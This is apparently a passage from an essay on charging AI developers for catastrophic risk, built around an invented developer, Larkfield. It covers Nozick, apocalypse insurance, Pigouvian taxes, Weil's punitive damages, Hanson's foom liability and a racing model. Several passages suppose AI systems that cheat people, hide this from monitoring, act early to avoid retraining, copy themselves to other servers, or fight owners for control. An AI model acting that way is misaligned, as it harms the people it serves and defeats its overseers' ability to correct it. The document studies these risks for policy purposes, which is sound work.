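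Nozick considers three policies for acts that merely risk crossing a boundary. Society could punish the act even if it hurts nobody, allow it if the person compensates anyone who gets hurt, or allow it if the person compensates everyone exposed. A restorative payment to the public would follow the third policy, but a year late. Nozick thinks compensating everyone exposed would be fairer than legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people grant each other the right to impose normal risks. A child who dies in an accident gets little from that bargain. Nozick also suggests that paying everyone exposed may be the next best option when the harm is death, because nobody can compensate the dead. His main worry is the enormous cost of calculating and delivering the payments.

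Nozick also thinks that people who ban a risky activity sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. If other motorists forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, they should compensate that person for the disadvantage, because almost everybody drives. But a factory's neighbours owe nothing to an owner they stop from using an unusually dangerous process. Training a frontier model is much more like running that factory than like driving. On Nozick's view, the public could probably have forbidden Larkfield's release without paying the company, which weakens any claim that Larkfield was entitled to its profit.

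### When everybody endangers everybody

If exposing someone to risk always created a debt, even careful motorists would owe money to every pedestrian they pass. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that imposing some risks requires the other person's consent and imposing others does not. Many philosophers believe in a right not to be exposed to risk, but Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, notes that they face notorious puzzles when they try to specify what it involves.

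Nozick considers a cut-off based on expected harm, under which an act violates your rights once the chance of damage multiplied by its size reaches a certain value. But theorists in his natural-rights tradition hold that stealing a penny violates your rights. If the certain loss of a penny counts, an expected loss of 25 cents presumably counts too, and so might the expected harm from years of ordinary driving past the same house. Nozick points out that a railway can endanger a passer-by as much as compulsory Russian roulette would if the gun had enough empty chambers. Society may allow the railway because it is valuable enough, but somebody has to judge that, and Nozick finds it hard to see how natural-rights theorists could set the cut-off in a principled way.

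Small risks also add up. A thousand acts may each carry too little risk to frighten anyone, yet together be alarming, and nobody is responsible for the total. Banning them all would be excessive, and deciding which to allow seems to require a central authority. Risks from AI releases can accumulate in the same way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2 percent chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If the risks are independent, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases at 2 percent each is slightly less than even.

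In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) criticises Nozick for treating each risky act as an isolated event in which one person endangers another. In ordinary life people both create risks and bear them, so Rabinowitz would judge public rules by their overall results and use democratic procedures to decide who sets them.

This view of risk also resolves the worry about motorists. Motorists endanger each other to a similar degree and all benefit from the roads, so their small debts roughly cancel out. A farmer who has never used AI imposes no comparable risk on Larkfield's owners, so nothing offsets Larkfield's debt to the farmer.

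Collecting the debt would still be difficult. Nozick observes that if a polluter costs each American 20 cents, no single victim will find it worth suing. He suggests letting any law firm sue on behalf of the public and distribute the money to people who claim a share. Larkfield's 25 cents raises the same problem, except that the victims live in every country.

### Paying for the risk or paying for the harm

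Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models and skip the same safeguard, but only one of the models causes a catastrophe. If liability depends on harm, the unlucky developer may lose everything while the lucky one pays nothing. Philosophers call it moral luck when people's blame or responsibility depends on things they did not control. The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder argued in 1990 that corrective justice can hold people liable for the risks they create, whether or not harm follows. David McCarthy defended liability for risk in 1996. On his view, as Handfield and Pisciotta explain in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, existing compensation practices may reflect a basic norm of holding people liable for imposing risk.

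Charging for risk treats the two developers alike, but it can leave victims badly off. Imagine 1,000 careless drivers, each with a 1 percent chance of doing $10,000 of damage to a different pedestrian. If each driver pays that pedestrian $100, the drivers pay $100,000 in total, which equals the expected damage. But about ten pedestrians will each lose $10,000 and have received only $100. If the unlucky drivers then compensate them in full, the drivers as a group will have paid for the same damage twice.

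Perry and the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein have argued that ideas close to McCarthy's are incompatible with central features of negligence law. Handfield and Pisciotta argue that these objections do not defeat McCarthy's own theory.

Nozick's discussion suggests a way to avoid paying twice. The pedestrians could pool their $100 payments and use the money to compensate the ten who get hurt. Or each pedestrian could sell the right to any future compensation for about $100. So a reliable promise to pay for harm is already a form of payment for risk. A driver with good insurance has given each pedestrian something worth $100 and owes nothing more if no accident happens.

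If Larkfield had carried $1 trillion of reliable insurance last year, it could say that it had already paid for the risk. But it had only its $5 billion. A 0.2 percent chance of receiving that money is worth $10 million, and the expected loss was $2 billion, so Larkfield left $1.99 billion uncovered.

This does not mean that Larkfield must now pay the public $1.99 billion. A pedestrian who gets home safely is in the same position whether or not the driver had insurance, but the uninsured driver saved the price of a premium. The debt therefore looks more like disgorgement, in which Larkfield gives up what it saved by operating without insurance, than compensation for a loss.

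### Apocalypse insurance

An ordinary insurance policy against human extinction would cost almost nothing, because the insurer would never have to pay out. In 2023 the AI researcher Nate Soares proposed "apocalypse insurance", under which AI developers would make advance payments to each person they endangered. Soares reasons that there is presumably a price at which he would agree to let somebody take a chance with his life. He calls it "just theft with extra steps" to take the gains from a huge gamble while leaving others with the losses.

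Payments would rise with the danger, making reckless development unaffordable. Soares does not expect any society to adopt the scheme, and favours a government-enforced global shutdown of AI development until people know how to proceed safely. The proposal is meant to show that even someone who wants very little government can consistently demand that developers pay for the risks they impose.

Commenters on the proposal doubted that anyone could set the price. If a probability measures personal uncertainty, people will have different figures, and if it measures a frequency, there are no past cases to count. One commenter used a forecast of a 0.38 percent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100 to estimate that the industry would owe about $100 billion a year. Häggström puts the current risk in double-digit percentages, which would make the amount at least 26 times larger. Another commenter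 feared that lawmakers could abuse their discretion over the figures to punish activities that a free society should allow.

Some people might refuse any price. One commenter would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if already worth $50 million. A developer would need everyone's agreement, so one such person could block the project. This objection is weaker for small risks, since people regularly accept slightly more dangerous jobs for higher pay. But if the government imposes a standard price on people who refuse, the payment is no longer a voluntary trade. Nozick's system, in which people may cross others' boundaries if they compensate them, has the same problem.

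Soares would also let developers pay partly with a share of the future wealth that AI might create. A commenter imagined a company that planned to keep 10 percent of the universe and give humanity the rest. The company could offer to keep 9 percent instead, and the extra 1 percent might be worth far more than the bill, yet the company would do nothing differently today. But without some way to pay from future wealth, the scheme might ban a project with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of creating a utopia. Soares agreed that the proposal left such details open.

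A promise of future wealth is a poor substitute for money now, because people receive nothing if the project kills everyone. The promise also gives the company little reason to be careful unless the share it must give up depends on how much danger it creates.

Apocalypse insurance is forward-looking because developers would pay before release, but it may also support a claim about last year's release. Somebody who takes a hire car without paying and returns it undamaged still owes the rental fee. If Larkfield should have bought people's agreement last year, it still owes them the price even though the outcome was safe. But the comparison assumes that people own their safety in something like the way a hire company owns its cars, and Rothbard would not have gone that far. Another commenter quoted his view that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before it counts as aggression,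 which would exclude much of the risk from AI.

### Asking eight billion people

Häggström imagines a family in a taxi approaching a canal bridge that has begun to lift. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family refuses. Writing in August 2025, before GPT-5 was released, Häggström compares this with OpenAI's decision whether to release the model. Unlike the driver, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the people whose lives a release might put at risk.

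Häggström acknowledges that the two cases differ. The odds of the jump are known, while nobody can reliably estimate the odds for a new AI model. A useful model also offers far more than five minutes saved, though the possible loss is far greater too. Häggström thinks that, on balance, these differences strengthen the case for restraint. The comparison shows most clearly that a good chance of success does not entitle the driver to decide alone.

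Doctors ordinarily need a patient's informed consent, but that rule is hard to apply to projects that affect millions of people. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that if everyone has a veto, a single objector can stop a dam or an airport, which would in effect prohibit large projects. But he thinks anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

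Häggström concludes that informed consent is the wrong standard for such projects, but still wants collective consent with democratic legitimacy. This would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. He thought neither condition was met when he wrote the paper.

A vote gives people a say without giving each of them a veto. Voters could decide how much risk to accept, which safeguards to require and what to pay people who bear more than their share of the risk. People who lost the vote would still face a danger they had rejected, as some do when a government approves a nuclear power station near their homes. People in other countries would have no say without an international agreement, and even an agreement would give them one only if their governments answer to them.

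Collective consent also has to come before the release. Voters could decide next year to excuse Larkfield for releasing last year's model, but this would be forgiveness, because Larkfield did not have their permission at the time. They could forgive only what the company owed them, not what it owed people elsewhere.

### What people would have agreed to

A developer might reply that people would have agreed to the risk if they had understood the benefits. The best support for this argument is a 2026 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about when to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. People alive today will die of ageing or disease unless something changes, and superintelligence might cure both. He therefore finds that even high chances of catastrophe can be worth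 accepting for existing people, though the best timing depends on how quickly safety improves.

The conclusion depends heavily on how much extra life people expect and how they value it. Take someone with 40 years left who is sure that superintelligence would give them 1,000 years if it did not kill them. If they value every year equally, they should accept up to a 96 percent chance of death. If they think survivors have only a 10 percent chance of getting the 1,000 years, the limit falls to about 71 percent. If they value 1,000 years only twice as much as 40, the limit is 50 percent even if survivors are certain to get the 1,000 years. Someone who cares mainly about their children's future, or about humanity continuing after them, might accept far less risk, so no single bargain would suit everyone.

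Bostrom's argument concerns what would be good for people, not what they have authorised. The philosopher A. John Simmons draws a similar distinction about governments, which Varden (2009) discusses in *Nozick's Reply to the Anarchist*. Showing that a state would be beneficial may justify having one, but Simmons thinks only people's actual consent gives it legitimate power over them. Similarly, a surgeon with an excellent success rate still needs a conscious patient's consent before operating.

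Warren notes that hypothetical consent generally matters when people cannot give explicit consent. Doctors may treat an unconscious accident victim because they cannot ask and most patients would agree. Developers cannot ask every person on Earth, but governments can hold votes and developers can wait for the results. Hypothetical consent is also much weaker when people have refused.

Even if the benefits were large enough, people would not have agreed to every risk Larkfield took. Someone who wanted the model would still have had reason to insist on the safeguard Larkfield skipped, just as a patient who agrees to surgery has not agreed to dirty instruments. Bostrom's argument may justify accepting the danger that remains after reasonable precautions, but it does not justify skipping precautions that were worth taking.

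### Whether payment can replace permission

Nozick's defense of the state relies on compensation instead of consent. He imagines people without a government who hire private agencies to protect them. One agency becomes dominant and stops outsiders from using risky methods to punish its clients. It compensates the outsiders by offering them protection.

Varden argues that compensation cannot justify the agency in stopping outsiders from using their own methods. If those methods are unreliable, the outsiders have no right to use them and the agency owes them nothing. If the methods are reliable, the agency has taken away a right without consent, and payment does not make that acceptable. The agency, as the stronger party, also decides what the outsiders receive, since they are forced to use its procedures.

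Varden's case is about law enforcement, but a similar problem arises with AI. If Larkfield had a right to impose the risk, it is unclear why it should pay. If it had no such right, paying the expected loss would not give it one. Larkfield's case would be even weaker if it estimated its own risk, set its own price and paid in free chatbot subscriptions. For law enforcement, Varden proposes a public authority, because no private party should impose its choice on everyone else when several procedures are reasonable. Estimates of AI risk differ at least as widely as those procedures do, which is a good reason not to let developers choose the figure.

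However, the dilemma leaves out acts that are right but still create a debt. A hiker caught in a blizzard may break into an empty cabin to survive, and still owe the owner for the door. The payment does not buy permission, because the emergency excused the hiker from asking. A developer could use this example only if releasing its model was similarly urgent. Bostrom's comparison with a fatal illness might support that claim for a superintelligence that could save lives, but not for an ordinary commercial release that could wait for a safeguard.

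Payment has a different role once the danger has passed. If Häggström's taxi driver ignores the family, jumps the bridge and lands safely, refunding the fare does not make the jump acceptable, but it would be odd for the driver to keep a bonus for arriving early. Larkfield can no longer ask permission for last year's release, so giving up an unfair gain may be the best remedy left. It can still ask before releasing the successor, and a government that collects money for the old model should not treat the payment as permission to release the new one.

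## Economic models: what charging for future risk achieves and leaves out

Economists can recommend charging Larkfield for its successor model without deciding whether the company has wronged anyone. They ask whether a charge is efficient, meaning that it maximizes total benefits minus total costs, regardless of who gets the benefits or bears the costs.

### A tax equal to the expected harm

The standard charge for an externality is a Pigouvian tax. Faivre and Cen explain that the economist Arthur Pigou argued for such taxes in 1920, with industrial smoke as one of his examples.

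Suppose Larkfield expects the successor to earn $5 billion before any spending on safety. The $800 million safeguard would halve the 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, and a second, $600 million safeguard would halve it again. The tax equals the expected harm to other people.

| Larkfield's choice | Profit without the tax | Tax | Profit after the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release with no safeguard | $5.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
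| Release with the first safeguard | $4.2 billion | $1.0 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Release with both safeguards | $3.6 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Do not release | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without the tax, Larkfield earns the most by skipping both safeguards. The tax leads it to buy the first but not the second, which would cost $600 million and prevent only $500 million of expected harm. The public still bears a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, which an efficient policy would not reduce further. If the successor earned only $1.5 billion, Larkfield would cancel it, because every way of releasing it would lose money after tax.

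A tax on the risk alone might stop a release that was good for the world on balance, because the developer's profit doesn't include what people gain from using a model for free. Weil would subsidise those benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers ignore the risks.

The tax also has to fall when a model gets safer. If the government charged $2 billion for every model above a certain size, Larkfield would pay the same with or without the safeguard, so it would not buy it. Adjusting the tax is hard because AI risk has no standard unit like the tonne of carbon. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a former advocate of carbon taxes, argues that nobody can yet reliably assess a model's danger before its release.

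### The same safety at someone else's expense

Efficiency requires somebody to pay for the first safeguard, but that need not be Larkfield. The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if people could bargain without cost, they would reach the efficient result whichever side the law favoured, and the law would decide only who ended up richer.

If the law makes Larkfield pay for the risk it creates, the company spends $800 million on the safeguard and pays $1 billion for the remaining risk. If the law lets it create the risk for free, the public could offer it $900 million to install the safeguard, which would remove $1 billion of expected harm. Larkfield would accept and keep $100 million after paying for the safeguard. The successor is equally safe either way, but Larkfield is $1.9 billion better off under the second law.

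In practice, eight billion people will not pool 11 cents each. One company can respond to a tax far more easily than the world can organise a payment. That is a good practical reason to charge the developer, but it does not show that the public has a right to the money. The tax changes Larkfield's decision because Larkfield loses the money, so it works equally well whether the government spends the revenue on roads or pays everyone at risk in advance.

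### Companies that cannot pay

If a government relied on courts instead of the tax to make Larkfield pay for a catastrophe, Larkfield would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the full damages. It could lose only its $5 billion, and a 0.2 percent chance of that loss costs it $10 million on average. Halving the chance would save it $5 million, so it would not spend $800 million on the safeguard. Weil adds in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much larger they get.

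Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the research on judgment-proof companies, including work by the economist Steven Shavell. Trout reports strong evidence from environmental cases, including Judson Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling, that companies take less care when bankruptcy limits what they can lose. The same research suggests that compulsory insurance can help. However, a company with few assets may also have a reason to take extra care, because victims cannot collect money it has spent on precautions, which makes precautions slightly cheaper for the company. Shavell notes that this effect shrinks as accidents become less likely. For Larkfield, it would reduce the cost of the $800 million safeguard by less than $2 million.

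### Making survivable accidents stand in for catastrophes

Weil wants developers to face strict liability because negligence would be hard to prove. A victim would have to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. A victim also could not argue that Larkfield should never have built the model, just as courts in negligence cases consider whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth making. Strict liability removes both obstacles. It also rewards developers for discovering new precautions, whereas negligence law requires them only to adopt established ones.

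Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release a model only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money instead. This matters most for developers that dismiss talk of catastrophe, because they would have to convince someone whose own money was at stake.

The remaining harms are too large to insure, and Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to cover these. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil sets each victim's award by multiplying three numbers:

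- the expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, judged by what a reasonable developer would have estimated at the time of release;
- the victim's loss as a share of all the survivable harm the developer could expect to cause;
- how closely that kind of injury is linked to the catastrophic risk, compared with the average for all the injuries.

An elasticity measures how much precautions that reduce an injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2.

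Suppose Larkfield releases the successor without the safeguard, creating $2 billion of expected catastrophic harm. The successor cheats some people out of $5 million and hides this from Larkfield's monitoring system. It also gives other people honest but mistaken tax advice that costs them $5 million. Precautions that halved the cheating would have cut the catastrophic risk by 45 percent, an elasticity of 0.9. Precautions that halved the bad tax advice would have cut it by 5 percent, an elasticity of 0.1. The average elasticity for the two harms is 0.5.

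The people it cheated receive $2 billion × ½ × (0.9 ÷ 0.5), or $1.8 billion. Those who got bad tax advice receive $2 billion × ½ × (0.1 ÷ 0.5), or $200 million. Larkfield pays $2 billion in punitive damages, plus $10 million in compensation. If it had expected this, it would have bought the safeguard, just as it would under the tax.

This sum matches the risk only if the survivable harm was certain to happen. If the chance was one in four, Larkfield would have expected to pay about $500 million, too little to justify the safeguard. Weil's formula can correct for this because it uses the survivable harm the developer expected beforehand. A one in four chance of $10 million in losses counts as $2.5 million, so the punitive award rises to $8 billion. But Larkfield has only $5 billion. The judgment-proof problem, which the proposal is meant to solve, therefore returns if the chance of a survivable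 accident is much below 40 percent, unless insurance also covers punitive damages.

American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and they are wary of awards that far exceed the victim's loss. In this example the ratio is 200 to 1. Weil thinks courts are unlikely to make the change and legislation is more promising. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how one system failed. For deterrence, the estimates only need to be right on average.

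Under this scheme, people who lost $5 million share $1.8 billion, while everyone else the model endangered gets nothing. That hardly matters for deterrence, but it would make the scheme a poor way to compensate the public for risk, because who gets paid would depend largely on chance.

### Disasters that give no warning

If a dangerous AI system behaves well until it can do irreversible damage, there will be no earlier, survivable injury to serve as a warning and give someone grounds to sue. In a reply to readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that the threat of liability would be too weak if developers expected few such warnings. Developers must believe that these injuries are likely, but the injuries need not happen, because a company that expects to pay for them may take enough care to prevent them.

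There are reasons to expect some such cases. An AI system might pursue a narrow goal even if it would be caught later. A more ambitious system might have to either act early or wait and risk its developer retraining it and changing its goals. Some early attempts would fail. Weil admits not knowing how common such cases would be.

A developer might also remove the warning signs without reducing the danger. Suppose a $1 billion filter would stop all of the successor's visible misbehaviour but leave the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 percent. If survivable harm were otherwise certain, the filter would save Larkfield $2.01 billion in damages, a net gain of $1.01 billion. The real safeguard would save it about $1 billion for $800 million, a net gain of only $200 million. Larkfield would therefore buy the filter, even though it would not make the world safer.

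Weil's formula prevents a milder version of this. If the filter reduced the injuries without eliminating them, the remaining victims would share the same $2 billion. But if it made injuries ten times rarer, the award would have to rise to $20 billion, and Larkfield could pay only $5 billion of that, so its expected bill would fall from $2 billion to $500 million. Weil's main defence is to weight the elasticity heavily, so that a company pays most for injuries whose best remedies also reduce the catastrophic risk. This helps a jury choose the right award, but it has no effect when no case reaches a jury.

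The economist Robin Hanson had earlier made a similar proposal in Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, and wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. He too combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and extra damages, but he calculates the damages from a checklist:

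Damages = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose M and F. N is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the AI was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it had a wide scope of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values changed greatly;
- it fought its owners for control of itself;
- it stole property from others.

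If H and M are both $10 million and F is 3, three conditions produce damages of $540 million and five produce $4.86 billion.

Hanson wanted his formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil objects that it is arbitrary, gives every condition equal weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. The checklist also suits an AI that escapes its owners' control better than one that criminals misuse. If the successor helped someone make a poison, perhaps two conditions would apply, and Larkfield would owe $180 million even if the case showed that the model could help with something far deadlier. The formula is easier to apply, but lawmakers would still need some idea of the risk to choose sensible values for M and F.

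Hanson expects warnings because a full "foom" requires many unlikely things to go wrong together, so for every complete disaster there should be many cases in which an AI tries to hide its plans or break free and fails. This is plausible for today's systems but less so for an AI clever enough to know that an attempt would probably fail. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks extinction is likely, said he could see Hanson's plan helping if governments enforced it worldwide. A reply to Hanson, also titled *Foom Liability*, recommended making the most ambitious AI labs insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage.

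### When insurance makes developers more careful

A tax or an insurance premium does not depend on warnings, because developers pay it before anything goes wrong. If an insurer charged Larkfield $2 billion without the safeguard and $1 billion with it, Larkfield would buy the safeguard. If the insurer could not tell whether the safeguard worked, it would charge the same either way, and Larkfield would skip it. Larkfield might then drop other precautions as well, since the insurer would pay for any accident, a problem economists call moral hazard.

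Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can fund safety research, inspect a company, refuse to cover it, or make it bear part of each loss. American car insurers jointly funded an institute that develops safer technology and rates how well vehicles withstand crashes. But insurers have underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged companies to comply only superficially or hide information.

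Insurers can also improve safety only if companies would otherwise be careless. Customers often punish companies for unsafe products, so insurance adds less in those cases. Trout expects it to help most with rare, very large accidents that hurt outsiders, such as a nuclear meltdown, or an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes. Companies tend to neglect the risk of such accidents because bankruptcy limits their losses, competitors are catching up, and their founders are overconfident.

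Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, through one specialised insurer that the developers would ideally own together. Larkfield could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would be insuring itself. Under joint ownership, each developer would lose money if another had an accident. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described a related scheme, "shared residual liability", which makes AI companies directly responsible for part of the cost of each other's catastrophic failures. Unlike ordinary liability, this would give them a reason to share safety tools with their rivals.

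Trout's argument covers accidents but not deliberate attacks or misuse, so it does little to address the risk of a terrorist using a model to build a weapon. A $1 trillion loss would also far exceed what insurers now cover. Compulsory insurance can increase the damages a developer is able to pay, but a large enough loss would still leave the developer judgment-proof.

### A race in which the size of the disaster drops out

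So far Larkfield has been choosing between releasing a model and not releasing it. A developer in a race chooses between releasing first and letting a rival do so. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every intellectual task humans can. The player that deploys first, the leader, expects to receive

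(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower expects to receive

SπV − (1 − π)D.

V is the economic value of AGI, and I is what the leader spends to deploy it. π is the probability that the AGI is safe, which rises as the players spend longer on safety research. S is the follower's share of the value. D is the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe, no matter who caused it.

A player deploys once leading is worth more than following. The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both values, so it cancels. The players therefore deploy when V reaches I / (π(1 − 2S)). If π is 0.9, S is 0.2 and I is 5, that threshold is 9.3.

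Suppose V is 15 and D is 100. The leader expects to lose 4.2 and the follower 7.3, so each player would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If D rises to 1,000, they expect to lose 94.2 and 97.3. Leading is still better by 3.1, so the larger disaster does not change the decision. Tan calls the range of V in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". It runs from 9.3 to 20.8 when D is 100, and widens as D grows.

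Fear of catastrophe can even speed up the race. Suppose the follower gets nothing, and one player thinks its own AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe while its rival's has an 85 percent chance. With D at 100 and I at 5, that player would deploy AGI of any positive value to stop the rival from going first.

These results depend on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other deploys anyway. If holding back gave both players more time for safety research, waiting would reduce the danger and D would matter again. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of going first. That model concerns the decision to start racing, while Tan's begins with the race under way.

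Tan's remedy is a private liability, D_p, that only the leader pays if its AGI is unsafe. Because the follower does not owe it, it does not cancel:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D_p) / (π(1 − 2S))

V* is the value at which leading becomes better than following. With the same numbers, raising D_p from 0 to 100 raises V* from 9.3 to 27.8. If D is also 100, deployment breaks even for the two players together at exactly 27.8.

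If the follower gets no share of the value, D_p has to be twice D to achieve this. An ordinary Pigouvian tax would be smaller, because it covers only harm to others and relies on polluters to consider harm to themselves. In Tan's race, the leader's own losses do not restrain it, because it would suffer the same catastrophe if its rival deployed. The liability therefore has to cover both players' losses. For two companies, the liability would have to be much higher, because most of the victims would be outside the race.

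Sharing the prize also slows the race. If the follower's share rises from 0.2 to 0.4, V* reaches 27.8 with no liability. Tan suggests combining liability with a windfall clause, a commitment to share the gains from AGI, because a player that expects to lose everything by coming second may accept almost any penalty for going first.

An efficient liability can still leave people worse off. When V is 27.8 and both D and D_p are 100, each player expects to lose 5. The total comes to zero only because the authority that collects the liability expects to receive 10. The follower did nothing to cause the danger, but gets no compensation unless the authority passes the money on.

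Under the formula, the leader pays only after a failure, when nobody may be left to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money beforehand and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no failure follows. This penalty is much heavier because the leader would lose 100 for certain instead of facing a 10 percent chance of losing it. V* for an uncertified AGI would be 194. With a certificate, the leader would get its deposit back and could still deploy at 9.3, so safety would depend on how good the certificate was. Tan concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still raise the threshold.

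### Taxes that raise money

A tax that fails to make Larkfield safer could still be worth having for other reasons. Faivre and Cen distinguish taxes that correct harmful behaviour from taxes that redistribute AI's gains and costs or pay for government oversight. Each purpose needs a different tax base (what the government taxes).

A corrective tax should fall on the harmful activity, or the closest thing to it that officials can measure. This is difficult for catastrophic risk because estimates of its probability and harm are speculative. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing upstream, close to the developer, when harm is hard to reverse. For example, once someone has made a frontier model without safeguards freely available, a tax on each use would come too late.

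A redistributive tax can fall on profits, whether or not they came from anything harmful. The revenue could help people who lose work to AI, or who live near data centres and have high electricity bills. But it reaches them only if the law reserves it for them. The companies also may not bear the full cost of the tax, since they can raise their prices.

Taxes could also pay for inspectors and tests. For the 2026 financial year, Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which works on AI testing and standards, up to $10 million. A $1 billion tax on Larkfield's successor would be a hundred times that amount. A tax for this purpose could be charged on large training runs, and it would not need to match the harm they might do. Tobacco companies already pay fees towards their own regulation.

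Taxes for redistribution or oversight do not depend on past wrongdoing, but unlike a corrective tax, they can usefully draw on past profits.

### Whether past costs matter to efficiency

The economic case against charging Larkfield for last year's risk is that Larkfield can no longer reduce it. Faivre and Cen hold that a corrective tax must fall on something the payer can still reduce. Under Tan's model, a $1.8 billion bill for last year's release would not affect how Larkfield races, for the same reason that D does not. Larkfield would owe the bill whether it led or followed.

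The bill might even make Larkfield slightly less careful. It would leave the company with $3.2 billion instead of $5 billion, and so with less to lose. If the successor had a 10 percent chance of doing $5 billion of damage, Larkfield's expected liability would fall from $500 million to $320 million. Compulsory insurance would remove this problem.

Although a charge for past risk cannot improve decisions already made, it also does not distort them. A tax on the successor raises prices and may discourage useful releases. A one-off bill for last year does not change the cost of serving another customer, so Larkfield has no reason to raise its prices and its shareholders bear the cost. If a government needs $1.8 billion for safety research, such a bill could be one of the least damaging ways to raise it, provided that investors do not expect another. That is hard to guarantee, since a government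 that has imposed one bill could impose another.

Developers take more care now if they expect a bill later, which is one reply to the claim that past costs are irrelevant. Weil's own proposal relies on such expectations. Suppose there is no tax on the successor, but a later government might charge Larkfield for the risk. The safeguard would reduce that bill by $1 billion, so Larkfield would spend $800 million on it only if it thought the chance of being billed was above 80 percent. At 25 percent, the safeguard would be worth only $250 million to it. A vague threat of future charges is therefore a poor substitute for a rule that developers know in advance. The threat matters most while legislators are still debating, and they could strengthen it by announcing that any charge they pass will cover releases from the day of the announcement.

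The threat should also depend on how much risk a company took, because a developer that expects to lose its profits regardless of risk will avoid profitable models, including safe ones. Tan's race is a partial exception, because the prize itself causes the haste. If the players expected a later government to take a quarter of the leader's winnings for the public, V* would rise from 9.3 to 13.9. If the government gave that money to the follower, V* would rise to 27.8. Who gets paid does matter for efficiency here, but the most effective recipient is the leader's rival, not the public that both players endangered.

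Another reply is that charging only newcomers protects the companies that took the early risks. A forward-looking tax would also cover Larkfield's next model, so the complaint applies only to last year's model. A newcomer releasing an equally dangerous model today would pay $1.8 billion for the safeguard and the tax, which Larkfield avoided. If the old model is still dangerous, exempting it is inefficient, because customers may stay with the riskier product if it is cheaper. The government can correct this by taxing the old model's continued use, which is still a charge for future risk.

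If the old danger has passed, the $1.8 billion is extra wealth that does not change what the newcomer must spend or what its customers will pay. It could still help Larkfield if the government requires large deposits or insurance, since a company with $5 billion can meet such rules more easily than one that has to borrow. Billing Larkfield would narrow the gap in wealth, but would not help the newcomer borrow unless the newcomer received the money.

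The exemption does the most damage just before the tax begins. If the tax starts in January, Larkfield can make $5 billion by releasing the successor without safeguards in December, $1.8 billion more than the $3.2 billion it would make by waiting. Backdating the tax to the day of its announcement would remove that incentive to rush.

Efficiency therefore supports charging for past releases that developers made after they could foresee the charge. It gives little reason to charge for earlier releases, except to raise money with little economic distortion. But an economist who sees no need to collect Larkfield's $1.8 billion also has little reason to object if others want to collect it once for fairness.

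## Estimates: how much risk past AI development imposed and what it would have cost

Larkfield's 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe is part of an invented example. Calculating what developers owe for past risk requires a numerical estimate for models that already exist. But real developers describe the danger of their released models in words such as "low", and most of the numbers in public debate are forecasts about AI systems nobody has built yet.

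### What experts expect by 2030

In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. They rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030.

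They did this once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI safeguards, and again assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts. These were the average chances of catastrophe for some of the most serious risks:

| Risk | No new safeguards | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
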